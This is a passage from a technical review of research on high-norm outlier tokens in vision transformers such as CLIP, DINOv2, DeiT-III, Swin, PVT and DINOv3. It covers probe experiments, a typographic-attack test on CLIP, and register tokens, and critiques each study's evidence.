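They used OpenAI's CLIP and about 1,000 images from RTA-100, a dataset of such attacks. Text-recognition software located the largest piece of text in each image, and they then moved the outliers onto the patches that contained it. An attack succeeds if CLIP matches the image more closely to the written word than to the real object.

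| Treatment | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 50.5% |
| Outliers moved onto the writing | 7.5% |
| Writing covered with the region's average color | 7.6% |

The object's correct label ranked first in 92.5% of cases after the intervention moved the outliers. Scrambling the whole representation would have brought that rate closer to 50%, so the intervention must have left much of the information about the object intact.

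Jiang and colleagues conclude that the network loses the information in outlier patches rather than moving it elsewhere. LayerNorm could cause this loss, because an outlier's few huge coordinates leave later layers with very little of the patch's earlier content. Attention in the early layers may already have copied some of the writing to other tokens, but evidently too little for most attacks to succeed.

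As a defense, the method has little advantage over covering the writing, because both first need software to find the text. It is more useful as evidence about outliers. A further control would be to move the same number of outliers onto background patches away from the writing, which should leave the attack rate near 50%.

### What the outliers in OpenCLIP-B contain

Baxevanakis and colleagues trained linear probes on OpenCLIP-B and compared the 2% of tokens with the highest norms to the rest. This cutoff is reasonable for OpenCLIP-B because the distribution of its token norms has two distinct peaks.

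| Probe | Normal tokens | Outlier tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification accuracy | 59.2% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy in predicting the exact grid position | 6.8% | 8.2% |
| Average distance from the true position, in patches | 3.87 | 6.38 |
| Error in reconstructing the patch's pixels | 572.5 | 983.7 |

The classification and reconstruction results agree with those for DINOv2 ViT-g. Outlier tokens contain more information about the image's class and less about their own pixels than ordinary patch tokens do. The [CLS] token does better still on classification, at 75.8%.

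The position probe is slightly more accurate on outliers, which goes against the claim that they lose their position information, but its average error on them is much larger. Always guessing the center of the image would give an average distance of 5.35 over all patches, lower than the probe's average on outliers. Baxevanakis and colleagues count OpenCLIP-B as support for the original claim, even though they say accuracy should take priority over distance.

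The probe may be more accurate on outliers even if they contain no information about their position. At least in DINOv2, outliers form more often at some grid positions than at others. A probe that detects outliers can therefore predict the position where they are most common. That prediction would be exactly right some of the time and far off otherwise, as in the table. To reach 8.2% this way, one of the 196 positions would have to hold 8.2% of all outliers, about 16 times an equal share. Several common positions, combined with a little position information in the tokens, could produce the same accuracy. Reporting the accuracy of the best fixed prediction for outliers would show how much of the 8.2% remains to be explained.

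Position is also much harder to predict from normal tokens in OpenCLIP-B than from those in DINOv2 ViT-g, so a token has less position information to lose when it becomes an outlier. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute the better local information in DINOv2 to its masked-patch loss, which OpenCLIP lacks.

### How the value projection filters outliers

Darcet and colleagues noticed that OpenCLIP's outliers barely disturb LOST, the object discovery method, when it uses value vectors. LOST's maps had spots on the background when they computed them from keys or queries, but not when they computed them from values. They suggested that the outliers lie in the null space of the value projection, which is the set of vectors that this matrix turns into zero. If an outlier is c + δ after LayerNorm, where c is the large common part and δ is the rest, then the value matrix W_V gives

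W_V(c + δ) = W_V c + W_V δ ≈ W_V δ,

because W_V c is close to zero.

Measurements of the last block support this. Baxevanakis and colleagues found that the tokens with high output norms in OpenCLIP-B have unusually short queries, keys and values. An outlier's short value makes it a useful place for an attention head to send unneeded attention. If a head puts 90% of its weight on a token whose value is nearly zero, the other patches contribute only a tenth of their usual amount, so the head adds very little to the token it is updating.

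One could easily test this by repeating the attention-bias experiment with the same averaged keys but all the added values set to zero. If accuracy stayed at 71.3%, the outliers in OpenCLIP-B would serve only to absorb attention, and the constant vector they contribute wouldn't matter.

The short keys are harder to explain, because these tokens attract a lot of attention. One possible explanation is that the other keys point away from the [CLS] query. A very short key gives a score near zero, which is the highest score if the others are strongly negative. With one outlier at a score of 0 and 195 other patches at −8, the outlier gets 1/(1 + 195e⁻⁸), or about 94% of the attention weight. In DINOv2-L, Baxevanakis and colleagues found that the outliers have long keys but short values. The two models may attract attention to their outliers in different ways, while both keep the outliers' values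 small.

The filtering explains why removing outliers hardly changes OpenCLIP's object discovery results. Jiang and colleagues measured a corloc of 30.8 before moving the outliers out of the image and 30.9 afterward. Both scores are low, so something other than outliers must limit how well OpenCLIP's features separate objects from the background.

### SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder

Newer encoders trained with captions still form outliers. In *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied SigLIP 2 as the encoder for an image generator. In its Base model, they found tokens with very high norms in the last few layers, most clearly in the second-to-last. The outliers were milder in the final output, where only about 0.1% of tokens had norms above 100.

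The public DINOv2-L shows a similar drop in outlier norms in its last block. Wu and colleagues suggest that SigLIP 2's reconstruction-related training objective may cause the drop in that model. DINOv2 also has a loss on individual patches, which could train the last block to remove the excess norm. But this can't be the full explanation, because DINOv2's ViT-g was trained with the same kind of loss and keeps its outliers at the output.

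Wu and colleagues describe the outliers in SigLIP 2 as much more severe than those in DINOv2. But their DINOv2 experiments used the Base model, in which other studies found no outlier tokens, so the comparison is weak evidence about the larger DINOv2 models.

Wu and colleagues plotted output norms for 10,000 images in So400, a larger SigLIP 2 model with about 400 million parameters, and found two separate groups of outliers. Searching for register neurons once and moving their activations removed only the more prominent group. They had to search the edited model again to find the neurons behind the other group. A single ranking can miss the second group's neurons because it averages over all outliers, so neurons that activate strongly on one group can fill the whole list. The method of Jiang and colleagues therefore needs a check for remaining outliers after each pass.

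*Perception Encoder* (2025) describes a related change in a caption-trained model with 1.9 billion parameters and 50 layers. Up to layer 32, each patch attends mainly to its surroundings. At layer 33, several background tokens abruptly become "global tokens" that every token attends to. The evidence is attention maps and similarities between tokens rather than norms, so these high-attention tokens may or may not be outliers.

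The model's features work best for tracking objects at layer 32, just before the global tokens appear. Tracking, which matches patches directly between video frames, scores 56.8 with that layer and 42.8 with the last. Segmentation and depth estimation peak later, at layers 44 and 39. *Perception Encoder* takes these later peaks as a sign that the information in global tokens is useful. The peaks alone don't establish this, because later layers also improve the ordinary patch tokens, and OpenCLIP-B classifies equally well when a constant replaces its outliers.

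The paper also suggests that raising the image resolution in stages during training discourages global tokens, because they can't stay in the same place. In CLIP, however, outliers have no fixed place, since shifting the image by one patch moves them. The 1.9-billion-parameter model developed global tokens even though it was trained with increasing resolution.

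## Label-supervised models: DeiT-III, Swin and PVT

DeiT-III is trained only on class labels, and it produces patch tokens with unusually high norms across its range of model sizes. Darcet and colleagues found these outliers in the Base and Large models, and Baxevanakis and colleagues found them in Huge.

The Small model is a borderline case because its norms have a long tail but no separate high group. *Registers in Small Vision Transformers* (Bach, Bakker et al., 2025) reports high-norm tokens in DeiT-III Small but finds that registers only partly reduce them, which fits a long tail better than a distinct group. *Understanding vision transformer robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection* (2026) compares attention maps from two DeiT-III Small models quantized to 4 bits. Bright spots move around in the maps of the model trained only on ImageNet-1k, while the maps of the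 model pretrained on ImageNet-22k stay stable. The training data may therefore affect these spots, though attention maps alone can't show whether they are outlier tokens.

Output norms are also a questionable measure for DeiT-III. Its loss uses only the final [CLS] token, and Hajimiri, Beizaee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locality-Attending Vision Transformer* that the final patch tokens of such a classifier get no direct supervision. The last block's changes to patch tokens therefore don't affect the loss, and they may cause some of the noise in DeiT-III's norm maps.

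The last block of DeiT3-M, a model between Small and Base in size, gives another reason to look one layer earlier. Baxevanakis and colleagues found many patches there with unusually short queries, keys and values but ordinary output norms. In OpenCLIP-B, patches with short keys are the outliers, so DeiT3-M may have similar outliers entering its last block that can't be detected from the output norms.

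### Which DINOv2 findings hold for DeiT-III

Baxevanakis and colleagues ran the same linear probes on DeiT3-M as on DINOv2 ViT-g, again counting tokens with the top 2% of output norms as outliers. The models have different grids and patch sizes, so only comparisons within each model are useful.

| Probe | DeiT3-M, normal | DeiT3-M, outlier | ViT-g, normal | ViT-g, outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification accuracy | 69.2% | 79.0% | 50.0% | 68.3% |
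| Error in reconstructing the patch's pixels | 801 | 1,506 | 337 | 926 |
| Accuracy in predicting the exact grid position | 7.5% | 7.1% | 45.5% | 7.6% |
| Average distance from the true position, in patches | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.67 | 7.41 |

DeiT3-M's outliers share three properties with DINOv2's. They contain more information about the image's class than normal tokens do, and their classification accuracy is within about two points of [CLS]'s 81.1%. They contain less information about their own pixels than normal tokens do, and they form on patches that resemble their neighbors.

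DeiT3-M doesn't clearly show the same loss of position information. Predictions of the exact position are half a point less accurate from outliers than from normal tokens, but they are closer to the true position on average. Both can happen if the outliers lie nearer the middle of the image, where a wrong prediction can't be very far off. Normal tokens also hold little position information, as in OpenCLIP-B, so the outliers have little to lose.

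DeiT-III also shares DINOv2's trouble with object discovery. Using LOST on PASCAL VOC 2007, Darcet and colleagues measured a corloc of 11.7 for their DeiT-III ViT-B and 35.3 for their DINOv2 ViT-L. The DeiT-III score more than doubles when the model is trained with registers, so outliers probably account for much of the failure.

### Swin and PVT: the same labels, a different architecture

Swin and PVT also learn from ImageNet labels, but they are hierarchical transformers. They start with a fine grid of tokens and shrink it in stages, so each remaining token covers a larger area. Baxevanakis and colleagues tested version 2 of both designs, using the Swin-S and PVT-b2 models.

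In Swin, each token attends only to tokens in its own small window, and the next block shifts the windows so that information can cross their borders. On a 64 by 64 grid, full attention compares about 16.8 million pairs of tokens, while attention within 8 by 8 windows compares about 262,000. By the last stage, the grid has shrunk to 8 by 8, so a single window covers the whole image.

In PVT, each token can attend to the whole image, but the earlier stages compute the keys and values from a coarser copy of the token grid, so each key represents a block of tokens. Overlapping convolutions create the first tokens and shrink the grid between stages. The MLP layers also contain small convolutions that mix each token with its neighbors.

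Neither model has a [CLS] token. Both classify the average of the final patch tokens, so the loss reaches all of those tokens. Hajimiri and colleagues note the drawback that, in a photograph of a bird, averaging also pushes the background tokens toward the class "bird".

The probes gave very different results for the two architectures:

| Probe | Swin-S, normal | Swin-S, outlier | PVT-b2, normal | PVT-b2, outlier |
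|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification accuracy | 74.1% | 76.2% | 69.3% | 63.5% |
| Error in reconstructing the patch's pixels | 3,945 | 3,687 | 3,826 | 5,132 |
| Accuracy in predicting the exact grid position | 19.4% | 13.4% | 37.8% | 100% |
| Average distance from the true position, in patches | 2.67 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 0 |

In Swin-S, probes on the highest-norm tokens do slightly better at both classification and reconstruction. Baxevanakis and colleagues conclude that Swin concentrates fine detail in a few tokens. A simpler explanation is that these tokens often lie on the object. In Swin's norm maps, high-norm tokens cluster on meaningful regions, unlike the isolated spots in DeiT-III or DINOv2. The percentile rule always selects 2% of tokens, so the probes don't show that Swin-S has a separate group of outliers.

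PVT-b2 does have a separate group of high-norm tokens. Its norm histogram has two humps, and so does that of every other PVT size except the smallest, b0. But in the same probe, PVT-b2's outliers give lower classification accuracy than its normal tokens, the opposite of the result for DeiT3-M, OpenCLIP-B and ViT-g. High-norm tokens can therefore form a separate group without carrying the extra class information that Darcet and colleagues found in DINOv2.

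Larger tokens could explain much of the high reconstruction error in Swin-S and PVT-b2, so the error doesn't necessarily support Baxevanakis and colleagues' suggestion that hierarchical transformers discard more detail. A final token in either model covers 32 by 32 pixels, four times as many as a patch in DeiT3-M. If the error is a sum over pixels, dividing it by four gives about 986 for normal tokens in Swin-S and 957 in PVT-b2, not far above DeiT3-M's 801.

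The link between long tokens and redundant patches is weak in Swin-S, where outlier patches resemble their neighbors only slightly more than normal patches do. PVT-b2 shows no link, but the test probably can't detect redundancy in this model. Outlier and normal patches both have about zero similarity to their neighbors, even though adjacent patches of sky, for example, should be similar.

### PVT's perfect position accuracy

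A linear probe can predict the grid position of every outlier in PVT-b2. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute this to the convolutions, which preserve spatial relationships throughout the network. But normal tokens pass through the same convolutions, and the probe correctly predicts the positions of only 37.8% of them.

The size of the grid suggests a more likely explanation. PVT-b2 ends with 7 by 7 tokens, and 2% of 49 is 0.98, so the cutoff selects about one token per image. If the longest token is always in the same place, such as one corner, a probe can simply detect that the token is long and output that position every time. Its accuracy would be 100% and its average error zero, even if the token contained no other information about its position.

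In an appendix to the replication, position accuracy rose steadily as the researchers narrowed the "outliers" from the top 50% of token norms to the top 2%. They conclude that higher-norm tokens contain more positional information. Accuracy would also rise this way if the highest-norm tokens came from fewer and fewer positions, because the probe would have fewer positions to distinguish.

A fixed position would also explain PVT's other unusual results. A token in one corner usually covers background, which could make it worse for classification than a random token. It would have no connection to redundant patches, because its position wouldn't depend on the image's content. Convolutions could create such a token, since they usually pad the image's edges with zeros, which makes corners and borders easy to detect. The attention layer in the ResNet version of CLIP behaves somewhat similarly,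 giving extreme attention to the last token in every image.

Counting the outliers at each of the 49 positions would show whether they occur only at one or a few fixed positions. Even with several fixed positions, accuracy could be perfect if the outliers at each had recognizably different vectors. Without that count, the result is poor evidence that PVT's outliers have a special role in storing position.

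### Background patches as a shortcut

Shi and colleagues offer an explanation that concerns all background patches, not just the few with high norms. A label describes the whole image without identifying which patches show the object. Attention can copy information from the object to any other patch, and most patches show background. They propose that the model therefore learns a shortcut, in which background patches come to encode the image-level meaning and [CLS] draws on them to represent it.

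Their measure is the Patch Score, the cosine similarity between patch token x and the image summary q:

Patch Score = (x · q) / (‖x‖ ‖q‖).

q is the final [CLS] token in a vision transformer and the average of the final features in a ResNet. The Point-in-Box score is the percentage of images in which the top-scoring patch lies inside the object's labeled box.

| Training | ResNet | Vision transformer | Vision transformer with registers |
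|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 68.4 | 42.7 | 41.5 |
| DINO | 71.1 | 45.3 | Not tested |
| OpenCLIP | 53.9 | 39.8 | 37.6 |

The transformer's Point-in-Box score is well below the ResNet's under all three kinds of training. The label-trained and OpenCLIP transformers have high-norm tokens, and registers remove these without raising the score. The DINO transformer has no high-norm tokens but scores almost as low.

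The table does not give the chance level, which is the average share of patches that the box covers. If boxes cover about 40% of the average image, the transformers' highest-scoring patches land in the box no more often than random ones. That would still be a poor result, but it would not show a preference for background.

### Tests of the shortcut

Shi and colleagues first masked parts of the input to a label-trained ViT-B/16. Masking the patches most similar to [CLS] didn't reduce accuracy, even when those patches made up 70% of the image, and sometimes raised it slightly, by 1.2% in one case. Masking the least similar patches reduced accuracy by up to 60%. The network therefore tends not to need the pixels in the patches most similar to [CLS], so the class information in those patches probably came from elsewhere in the image.

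This supports the idea that meaning spreads from object to background, but it doesn't establish that [CLS] relies on the background tokens, because the network can still build its summary from the remaining patches when a patch is masked at the input. Replacing the background tokens in a late layer, after they have absorbed information from the object, would be a better test of that reliance.

The researchers also tracked the Point-in-Box score during training. It stayed between about 0.42 and 0.44 while classification accuracy rose, and a ResNet-50 scored higher throughout. They conclude that the spread of meaning starts at the beginning of training. But the score would also stay flat if it were near chance level throughout, so the score of an untrained network would be an important control.

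Training a Base model with 28-pixel patches instead of 16-pixel ones cut the proportion of background tokens by about 10%. Point-in-Box rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while classification accuracy fell from 62% to 55%.

Most of the measured eight-point increase could be due to chance. Suppose background initially makes up 60% of patches, so a random patch lands in the box 40% of the time. If the background share drops by a tenth, to 54%, the random rate rises to 46%. If it drops by ten percentage points, the random rate rises to 50%. The measured increase is hard to interpret without correcting for this change in the random rate.

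Restricting attention gives stronger evidence, because it leaves the patch grid and the chance level unchanged. In a Small model, Shi and colleagues replaced global attention with attention inside windows of size 4:

| Layers with windowed attention | ImageNet accuracy | Point-in-Box |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | 50.1 |
| Four of the 12 | 71.7 | 52.1 |
| All | 63.9 | 59.8 |

A distant background patch can't easily absorb the object's meaning if it can't attend to the object. The scores moved in the predicted direction, and using windows in four layers reduced accuracy only slightly. Even with windows in every layer, the model still scored below the label-trained ResNet's 68.4. Measuring Point-in-Box on Swin would show whether its shifted windows have the same benefit in a network designed around them.

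### LaSt-ViT: building the summary from selected patches

Shi and colleagues then changed how the network forms its image summary. Their method, LaSt-ViT, builds the summary directly from the patch tokens, choosing different patches for different coordinates:

1. Treat the coordinates of each patch token as a signal, and smooth it by taking a Fourier transform, reducing the high frequencies and transforming back.
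2. Give every coordinate j of every patch i the stability score x̂ᵢⱼ / (|x̂ᵢⱼ − xᵢⱼ| + ε), where x̂ is the smoothed value, x the original, and ε a small constant that prevents division by zero.
3. For each coordinate, select the K patches with the highest scores.
4. Average the original values from those patches to get that coordinate of the summary.

The rationale is that object tokens should vary more smoothly from one coordinate to the next than background tokens. This is hard to justify in an ordinary transformer, because the order of the coordinates is arbitrary. Reordering them along with the matching weights would leave the network's predictions unchanged but change the stability scores. However, training with the new pooling could make the order meaningful.

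LaSt-ViT raised Point-in-Box from 42.7 to 55.1 with label training, from 44.5 (45.3 in the earlier comparison) to 69.7 with DINO, and from 39.8 to 50.1 with CLIP. It also improved results on tasks that depend on individual patches. Rough segmentation by thresholding the Patch Scores of a label-trained Small model improved from 29.5 to 41.9 on PASCAL VOC 2012. With CLIP ViT-L/14, segmentation by comparing patches with text vectors rose from 17.1 to 72.4 on a 20-class VOC benchmark. For object discovery, the DINO version reached a corloc of 64.4 on VOC 2007, above LOST's 61.9.

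A comparison of pooling methods in a caption-trained ViT-B/16 suggests which part of LaSt-ViT matters:

| Pooling | ImageNet accuracy | VOC segmentation | COCO segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 55.8 | 10.7 | 3.3 |
| Maximum value of each coordinate | 53.1 | 71.9 | 12.2 |
| LaSt-ViT, K = 1 | 53.5 | 72.7 | 13.5 |
| LaSt-ViT, K = 98 | 56.2 | 75.9 | 18.0 |
| Average of all 196 patches | 55.3 | 13.5 | 4.8 |

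Simple maximum pooling provides most of the improvement on VOC, so the main benefit there comes from selecting patches, not from the Fourier step. LaSt-ViT has a larger advantage over maximum pooling on COCO, and it doesn't lose classification accuracy as maximum pooling does. Averaging every patch gives poor segmentation, as expected if averaging trains the background to match the label. But averaging alone can't explain low Point-in-Box scores, because ResNets also average their features and score much higher.

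### Is a high Patch Score the same fault as a high norm?

Shi and colleagues argue in an appendix that high-norm tokens are a late effect of the background shortcut. Patch Scores are disordered from the start of training in models of every size, whereas high norms appear only in the middle or late stages in larger models. Regions with higher norms usually have higher Patch Scores, and LaSt-ViT both improves the scores and removes the outliers. Shi and colleagues suggest that the shortcut leads to uneven gradient updates, which gradually reinforce a few activations.

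The two faults affect very different numbers of patches. In the masking test, the researchers could mask 137 of 196 patches, starting with the highest-scoring ones, without harming accuracy. Outliers typically make up about 2% of tokens, or about four of the 196. Most patches with high Patch Scores therefore can't be outliers, and moving the few outliers into registers changes little in the rest of the background.

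DINO is the hardest case for the proposed causal link because it has a low Point-in-Box score but no outliers. Shi and colleagues attribute the lack of outliers to DINO's training on small crops, which supplies some of the missing local supervision. But if local supervision corrected the underlying cause, it should have improved DINO's Patch Scores too. The shortcut may help outliers form but isn't enough to produce them.

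LaSt-ViT's effect on norms may also have another explanation. Unlike a standard [CLS] classifier, its pooling connects the loss directly to the final patch tokens. This direct supervision might remove the outliers even if the background shortcut remains. The model that averages all 196 patches would be a good control. If it had normal norms but still segmented poorly, the outliers and the poor segmentation would have separate causes. But direct supervision doesn't always prevent high-norm tokens, since PVT averages its final patches and still has a separate high-norm group.

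Findings also differ on how common the background effect is. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) applied each model's classification head to its individual patch tokens. For every image, they compared the correct class's average score on the object with its average score on the background. In most label-trained transformers, the object scored higher in over 90% of images, including 98.4% for a standard ViT-B/16 and 92.2% for the Base version of DeiT, DeiT-III's predecessor. In DeiT Small, the object scored higher in only 1.4% of images. In caption-trained models, it scored higher in only 1.5% to 22.5%.

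These results conflict with the idea that label training generally makes background patches represent the class. Part of the difference comes from the measures. Point-in-Box depends on one patch, which can lie on the background even when object patches score higher on average. The Patch Score also compares a patch with the entire [CLS] vector, which may include a large component that is the same for every image and unrelated to the class. A background patch could get a high score by matching that component. Subtracting the average [CLS] vector before computing the similarity would prevent this.

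Schaffer and colleagues found that neither norms nor registers explain which models favor the background. Registers raised the share of images with higher object scores from 75.6% to 96.8% in DINOv2 ViT-g but lowered it from 63.5% to 41.1% in ViT-L. The reversed pattern in some classifiers also concerns the tokens' direction, not their length.

They also proved that a classifier can favor either the object or the background with the same loss. A simplified calculation shows why. Let eₙ be the evidence for a class in patch n, and let E be the total over all patches. Suppose attention adds αE to every token, where α is a fixed number, and the classification head divides by α and takes the logarithm. If [CLS] starts at zero, its result is log E for any α. The result for a patch is log(E + eₙ/α), which does depend on α.

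For example, take an object patch with evidence 8 and three background patches with evidence 1 each, so E = 11. With α = 1, the object patch has a value of 19 before the logarithm and each background patch has 12. With α = −1, the values are 3 and 10, so the background scores higher. The value for [CLS] is 11 in both cases, and the predictions are identical. Schaffer and colleagues found that small transformers trained on the same data could end with either pattern, depending only on the random seed.

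High scores on the background are therefore not evidence of a poor classifier, or even of a shortcut. But they matter when someone uses the patch tokens directly, as in segmentation with CLIP, where each patch needs to match the name of what it shows. Registers are unlikely to fix that problem, because it affects many patches with ordinary norms.

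## Training with register tokens

Registers are extra tokens that can take on high norms in place of the image's patch tokens. Darcet and colleagues trained DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models with and without registers. With registers, the outliers disappeared from the patch tokens in all three families, but the effect on object discovery ranged from a very large gain to a small loss.

### The method and its cost

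Adding R registers to a vision transformer takes three changes:

1. After the patch embedding layer, append R extra tokens to the sequence. Each starts from its own learned vector, which is the same for every image, as with [CLS].
2. Run all the layers as usual. Registers attend to the other tokens, and the other tokens attend to them.
3. At the output, discard the registers and keep only [CLS] and the patch tokens.

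The network discards the registers during training too, so the loss doesn't depend on their final values. Training changes the registers only through their effect on the remaining tokens.

The mechanism comes from *Memory Transformer* (2020), in which Burtsev and colleagues added memory tokens to a text model and improved its translations. In 2022, Sandler and colleagues added such tokens to vision models, but only for fine-tuning, and found that they didn't transfer well between tasks. Darcet and colleagues added them during pretraining, for a new reason. They argued that large vision transformers already use some patches as memory, and that registers merely move this behavior to tokens where it does no harm.

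Four registers increase the computation by less than 2%, and 16 increase it by up to 6%. Most of the computation in these models grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so these figures are close to the increase in sequence length. A 224-pixel image gives a model with 14-pixel patches 257 tokens including [CLS], and four registers make that sequence 1.6% longer. The relative increase is smaller for larger images, which have more patches. Four registers add 4,096 parameters to a ViT-L, which has about 300 million.

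The main drawback of registers is that they have to be present during pretraining, so anyone who wants them in an existing model must retrain it or find a substitute.

### Three families, three results

Darcet and colleagues trained each model once without registers and once with four. The table gives their results for linear probes on ImageNet classification, ADE20k segmentation and NYU depth estimation, and for object discovery with LOST on PASCAL VOC 2007. Higher is better on every measure except depth error.

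| Model | Registers | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20k overlap | NYU depth error | LOST corloc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 0 | 84.3 | 46.6 | 0.378 | 35.3 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 4 | 84.8 | 47.9 | 0.366 | 55.4 |
| DeiT-III ViT-B | 0 | 84.7 | 38.9 | 0.511 | 11.7 |
| DeiT-III ViT-B | 4 | 84.7 | 39.1 | 0.512 | 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B | 0 | 78.2 | 26.6 | 0.702 | 38.8 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B | 4 | 78.1 | 26.7 | 0.661 | 37.1 |

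Registers cause no meaningful loss in probe performance, with the largest drop being 0.1 points of ImageNet accuracy. OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy also stays about the same, at 60.1% with registers and 59.9% without.

Training with register tokens improves object discovery by 20.1 points in DINOv2 and 15.4 in DeiT-III but lowers it by 1.7 in OpenCLIP. The same pattern holds on two other datasets, including COCO 20k, where DINOv2 rises from 26.9 to 42.0 and DeiT-III from 10.7 to 25.1, while OpenCLIP falls from 31.0 to 27.9.

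The uneven results probably come from the vectors that LOST compares. Darcet and colleagues gave it keys from DINOv2 and values from the other two models. OpenCLIP's value projection already filters out most of the outliers, so registers had little left to fix. DeiT-III's large gain suggests that its value projection doesn't filter them. Registers might improve LOST's results on OpenCLIP's keys, which the outliers disturb. That gain would have little practical relevance, though, because users can choose the values instead.

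The filtering can't explain why OpenCLIP got slightly worse. The drop appears on all three datasets, but it could be chance, because there was only one training run per setting. The datasets all test the same two networks, so they don't provide independent evidence about training.

OpenCLIP gained most on depth estimation, where its error fell by about 6%, compared with 3% for DINOv2. The depth probe uses the output tokens, and the last layer's value projection doesn't remove outliers from these. The error measure also squares each mistake, so a few very bad patches can raise it substantially. As a rough illustration, if 98% of patches had an error of 0.661 with or without registers, an error of 1.8 on the other 2%, the outliers, would raise the overall error to 0.702. A segmentation score doesn't depend on how far off each wrong prediction is, which may be why OpenCLIP's barely changed.

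Registers don't solve every problem with object discovery. DINOv2 with registers is still 6.5 points below the 61.9 that Siméoni and colleagues reported for the original DINO. DeiT-III's 27.1 is below the scores of both older label-trained convolutional networks in their comparison. Something besides outliers must be limiting DeiT-III's score. The tendency of background patches to resemble [CLS] is a good candidate, since Shi and colleagues found that registers don't reduce it.

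### How many registers?

Darcet and colleagues trained DINOv2 ViT-L/14 with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 registers. One register removed the visible artifacts from the attention maps and brought most of the improvement in segmentation and depth estimation. Those two tasks seemed to have an optimal number of registers, while ImageNet accuracy kept improving as they added more. They settled on four, and most later models use the same number.

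Sun and colleagues saw massive activations in only one of ViT-g's four registers, which fits the finding that one register is enough. The other three must be doing something else, or nothing very important. When Darcet and colleagues averaged the last layer's attention over many images, one register attended mostly to the borders and the others to more central areas. In some individual images, different registers attended to different objects. The training loss doesn't require this division, and a few attention maps can't show whether the network benefits from it.

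*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* suggests that DINOv2-S needs three of its four registers, because spots resembling outliers returned to the attention maps after the researchers replaced two registers with average values. But removing registers from a network trained with four doesn't show how many it would have needed from the start, since a network trained with one can learn to concentrate the work in that register. The result also conflicts with the register-averaging tests described earlier.

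### Does a register take over the outliers' role?

In a DINOv2 model with four registers, Darcet and colleagues found that all the high-norm tokens were registers rather than patch tokens.

They also compared what a linear probe could read from the tokens. Using photographs of aircraft, they trained classifiers on single tokens from a model without registers and from another with one register:

| Token | Accuracy without registers | Accuracy with one register |
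|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 84.6% | 85.2% |
| Normal patch | 15.5% | 14.5% |
| Outlier patch | 73.3% | None left |
| Register | None | 71.1% |

The type of aircraft can be predicted almost as well from the register as from an outlier patch, while the scores for [CLS] and normal patches hardly change. This is good evidence that the register collects the same kind of global information. The network may not need this information, however, because DINOv2 classifies equally well with registers fixed at their average values.

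The outliers' norms covered a broad range, whereas the norms of the registers that replace them clustered around a few values. Darcet and colleagues did not explain this difference. A likely reason is that each register starts from the same vector in every image, while an outlier starts from the embedding of whichever patch it occupies. If each register ends with its own typical norm, a histogram of register norms will have a separate narrow peak for each register.

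Registers seem to have little effect on how much local information non-outlier patch tokens hold. A probe predicted grid position correctly for 66.3% of non-outlier patches in a model without registers and 65.8% of all patches in a model with four. Pixel reconstruction error was 15.9 for the first group and 16.0 for the second. The gains in segmentation and depth estimation therefore probably come from the few patches that would otherwise have become outliers.

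### Small gains at every DINOv2 size

In their 2026 replication, Baxevanakis and colleagues could test registers only in DINOv2, the one family in their study with public versions of both kinds. They confirmed that ViT-g's attention maps are clean with registers, and measured ImageNet accuracy using the published classifiers:

| DINOv2 size | Without registers | With registers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
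| Small | 81.15 | 81.65 | 0.50 |
| Base | 84.33 | 84.71 | 0.38 |
| Large | 86.12 | 86.80 | 0.68 |
| Giant | 86.90 | 87.29 | 0.39 |

Removing outliers can't fully explain these gains, because the Small and Base models have no outliers and still improve about as much as the giant model. If the benefit came from cleaning up patches, it should be concentrated in the two larger sizes.

The two versions of each model come from separate training runs, which would give somewhat different accuracies even with identical settings. Nobody has measured this variation for DINOv2, since that would mean training the same large model several times. It adds to the test's sampling error, which is small, at about 0.16 points for a model with 85% accuracy on 50,000 images. Gains in all four comparisons look more convincing than a gain in any one. But if the smaller register models learned from a shared giant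 teacher, as the original ones did, a teacher that happened to be good would raise the accuracy of all of them.

The same caution applies to studies that use these public pairs for other tasks. Wu and colleagues trained an image generator on features from DINOv2-B and got better images from the version with registers. *DINO-QPM* (2026), which builds an interpretable image classifier on top of DINOv2, reports a significant benefit from registers after comparing several model sizes. These results are useful for choosing a checkpoint, but they are weaker evidence that outliers caused the difference, especially for DINOv2-B.

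Keeping the registers that the method discards does not help on ImageNet. Adding them to a classifier that already had [CLS] and the average patch changed its accuracy by less than 0.2 points in either direction. When Baxevanakis and colleagues used the registers in place of [CLS], accuracy fell from 82.28% to 81.60% in the Small model and from 85.07% to 83.44% in Base, but only from 86.62% to 86.58% in Large. This might mean that Large's registers can replace [CLS], or that its average patch token is sufficient without either. A classifier trained on the average patch alone would distinguish between these explanations. All of these classifiers come from a single random seed, and the researchers say that the slight improvement in one of the Large models could be chance.

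### DINOv3: clean norms, other faults

DINOv3 is the most prominent model family to adopt registers. Its main model has 6.7 billion parameters and four registers. *DINOv3* compares registers with two alternatives from language model research in runs of 150,000 steps, done before the full training run of a million steps.

One was the attention bias that Sun and colleagues had proposed, which gives attention an extra learned key and value. The other, which the team calls value gating, adds a learned vector v′ to the attention output without a key:

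Attention(Q, K, V; v′) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V + v′.

Unlike with the attention bias, every token receives the same amount of v′, whatever its query.

| Method | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20k overlap | Patch norms at the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 53.2 | High on sky and other plain areas |
| Four registers | 86.6 | 53.0 | No outliers |
| Attention bias | 86.5 | 52.7 | Fewer outliers, but some remain |
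| Value gating | 86.3 | 52.2 | Higher overall, without clear outliers |

Registers were the most effective at removing outliers. The attention bias did worse here than in Sun and colleagues' small GPT-2 models, where it eliminated massive activations. Value gating seems to have replaced a few tokens of very high norm with many of fairly high norm.

The team chose registers because they gave the best performance, but registers were best only on ImageNet, and segmentation was slightly better with no fix. The differences between the top two rows are too small to mean much, particularly with single runs. The comparison mainly shows that a model can have obvious outliers and still do well on a linear segmentation probe, at least after 150,000 steps. Outliers might have done more harm later in training, and a test like LOST would probably have been more sensitive to them.

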